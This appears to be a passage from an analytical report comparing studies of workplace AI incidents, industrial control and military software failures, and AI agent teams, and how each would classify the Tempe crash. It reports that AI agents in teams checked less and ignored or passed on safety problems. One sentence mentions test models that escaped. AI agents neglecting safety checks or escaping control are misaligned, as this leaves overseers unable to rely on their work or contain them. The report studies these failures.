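In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) could match 214 of 286 workplace incidents from a public database to particular work tasks. They attributed 179 of these 214 (84%) to a mismatch between the AI system and what workers wanted from it. The body of the paper describes 1,387 news reports about the 286 incidents, but the abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports.

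The researchers asked 202 workers which trait they would prefer for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "imaginative" and "practical". They then used a language model to judge from the news reports whether the system had shown the opposite of the preferred trait, and whether the incident would still have happened without that opposite trait. In one case, a South African legal team used a research tool that invented court judgments. The workers wanted a practical tool for that task, so the researchers counted an imaginative one as a mismatch.

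The 84% figure is much less informative than it looks. In the most common mismatch, found in 59% of the affected tasks, the system was "basic" and workers wanted it to be "precise". Nearly any wrong answer fits that description. Workers will almost always prefer a precise system to one that makes mistakes, so the method can count an ordinary error as a mismatch, whatever its cause. The study offered no competing explanation, such as poor training data or a manager who ignored a warning.

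The researchers also estimate that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, although their own counts (293 out of 378) give 78%. Both figures come from a survey of 197 developers, most of whom had no involvement with the systems that failed. The researchers treat a mismatch as a design decision if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers disliked. This comparison is reasonable evidence that developers and workers want different things, but it doesn't reliably show who caused a particular incident. A company could still use the trait survey before buying a system, when the answers can affect its decision.

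### Older control systems and military software

In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned the main cause of each to a stage of the system's life.

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
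| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Engineers still quote the 44%, usually to argue for more work on requirements. That is good advice, and Tempe supports it, but the figure is unreliable. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 29% and 61%. None of the systems contained learned components. Because the study assigned every incident to a stage, it could not have found that some failures had no identifiable fault at any stage.

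Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looked for causes in how the US military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, contractors write the requirements, build the system and let users test it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding compared this explanation with Perrow's theory and with the view that well-run organisations can keep complex systems safe.

In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer supplied correct altitudes, but the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. Years earlier, an engineer had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing whether an aircraft was rising or falling. Without that display, operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves during combat.

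In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* became confused about which station controlled the ship, and it collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy had replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. Crews it later surveyed overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls.

Ding's fourth case went well. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the flight-planning software couldn't handle the number of flights, and a team that worked closely with its users fixed it within 12 hours. One success over 17 days is weak evidence for a method, but it shows that quick feedback can make fast fixes possible.

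The *Vincennes* case has a hindsight problem, since engineers lose many arguments about displays and historians remember the one that preceded a disaster. Ding's good answer to part of this is that government auditors had interviewed people about weak testing of the ship's combat system before the ship shot down the airliner, so at least that criticism didn't depend on knowing the outcome.

Other parts of the evidence favour Perrow. According to some reconstructions, the ship's computer changed the airliner's tracking number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing, so when the crew asked about the old number, they received information about the wrong aircraft. One of the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 involved radars that produced false missile tracks when they worked close together. Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to discover the radar interaction,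 but argues that the tracking-number problem needed only an alert when a number changed. This argument is persuasive, but an alert is much easier to propose once someone has identified the problem.

Ding also found that the 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that built the combat system. Military boards of inquiry usually consist of operators, who may not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Anyone who counted the causes in such reports would find many attributed to human error.

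### Teams of AI agents

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary one condition at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams behaved less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

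Adding a second checker can let more errors through. If one agent catches 90% of errors, two that work independently and just as carefully catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, fewer than one agent alone.

This result supports the view that failures can be emergent, created by interactions between agents. The unsafe behaviour appeared in the team and not, to the same degree, in an agent working alone, so testing each agent separately would have missed it. The result also supports the opposing view that engineers can often anticipate and prevent such failures. Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in people since the 1960s, so it was a reasonable thing to look for, and a small change to the design reduced it. The experiment doesn't show what share of real-world failures arise this way.

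After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and gave each person a different main duty. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other recorded events and acted as a second observer. Without that division, each might have assumed that the other was watching.

### One crash, seven classifications

The difficulty of adding these studies together becomes plain if each has to classify the same event. For the Tempe crash, the results would be roughly these:

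| Source | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| NTSB | The employee's inattention, with the company's safety culture contributing |
| Macrae | All five sources of risk, acting on one another |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | Either software or human error, but not both |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | A "basic" system where the employee needed a "precise" one |
| Health and Safety Executive | A fault in the specification |
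| Ding | A development process that made too little use of what test drivers had seen |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Possibly diffusion of responsibility, between the software and the employee |

Only the first two rows are actual findings about Tempe. The rest are inferred from the categories each study used. All of the classifications are plausible, and several could be correct at once. But the published percentages can't be meaningfully combined, because the studies addressed different questions. Most of the studies also had no category for a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

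The published record is also biased by which failures investigators can explain and publish. Suppose that half of 1,000 failures come from faults in one part and half from unexpected interactions. If investigators identify and publish a cause for 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second, the record will contain 450 failures from faults and 150 from interactions. Faults in one part will then account for three-quarters of published failures, but only half of all failures. Nobody knows the real rates, so this bias cannot be corrected.

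The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because companies have a financial reason to call failures emergent. Companies write many of the accounts themselves, as Waymo did for its closed-lane incidents and Anthropic did for its escaped test models. News reports favour deaths and strange stories over dull failures like those *Sentry*'s crew recorded.

A shuttle company can keep better records than most of these studies had. It could log every unplanned stop, including those with no consequences, and let reviewers assign each stop several causes or mark the cause "unknown". Two people should classify each stop separately before comparing answers. If they agree only two-thirds of the time, as the language models did for *Sentry*, the company should rewrite its categories before drawing any conclusions from the totals.
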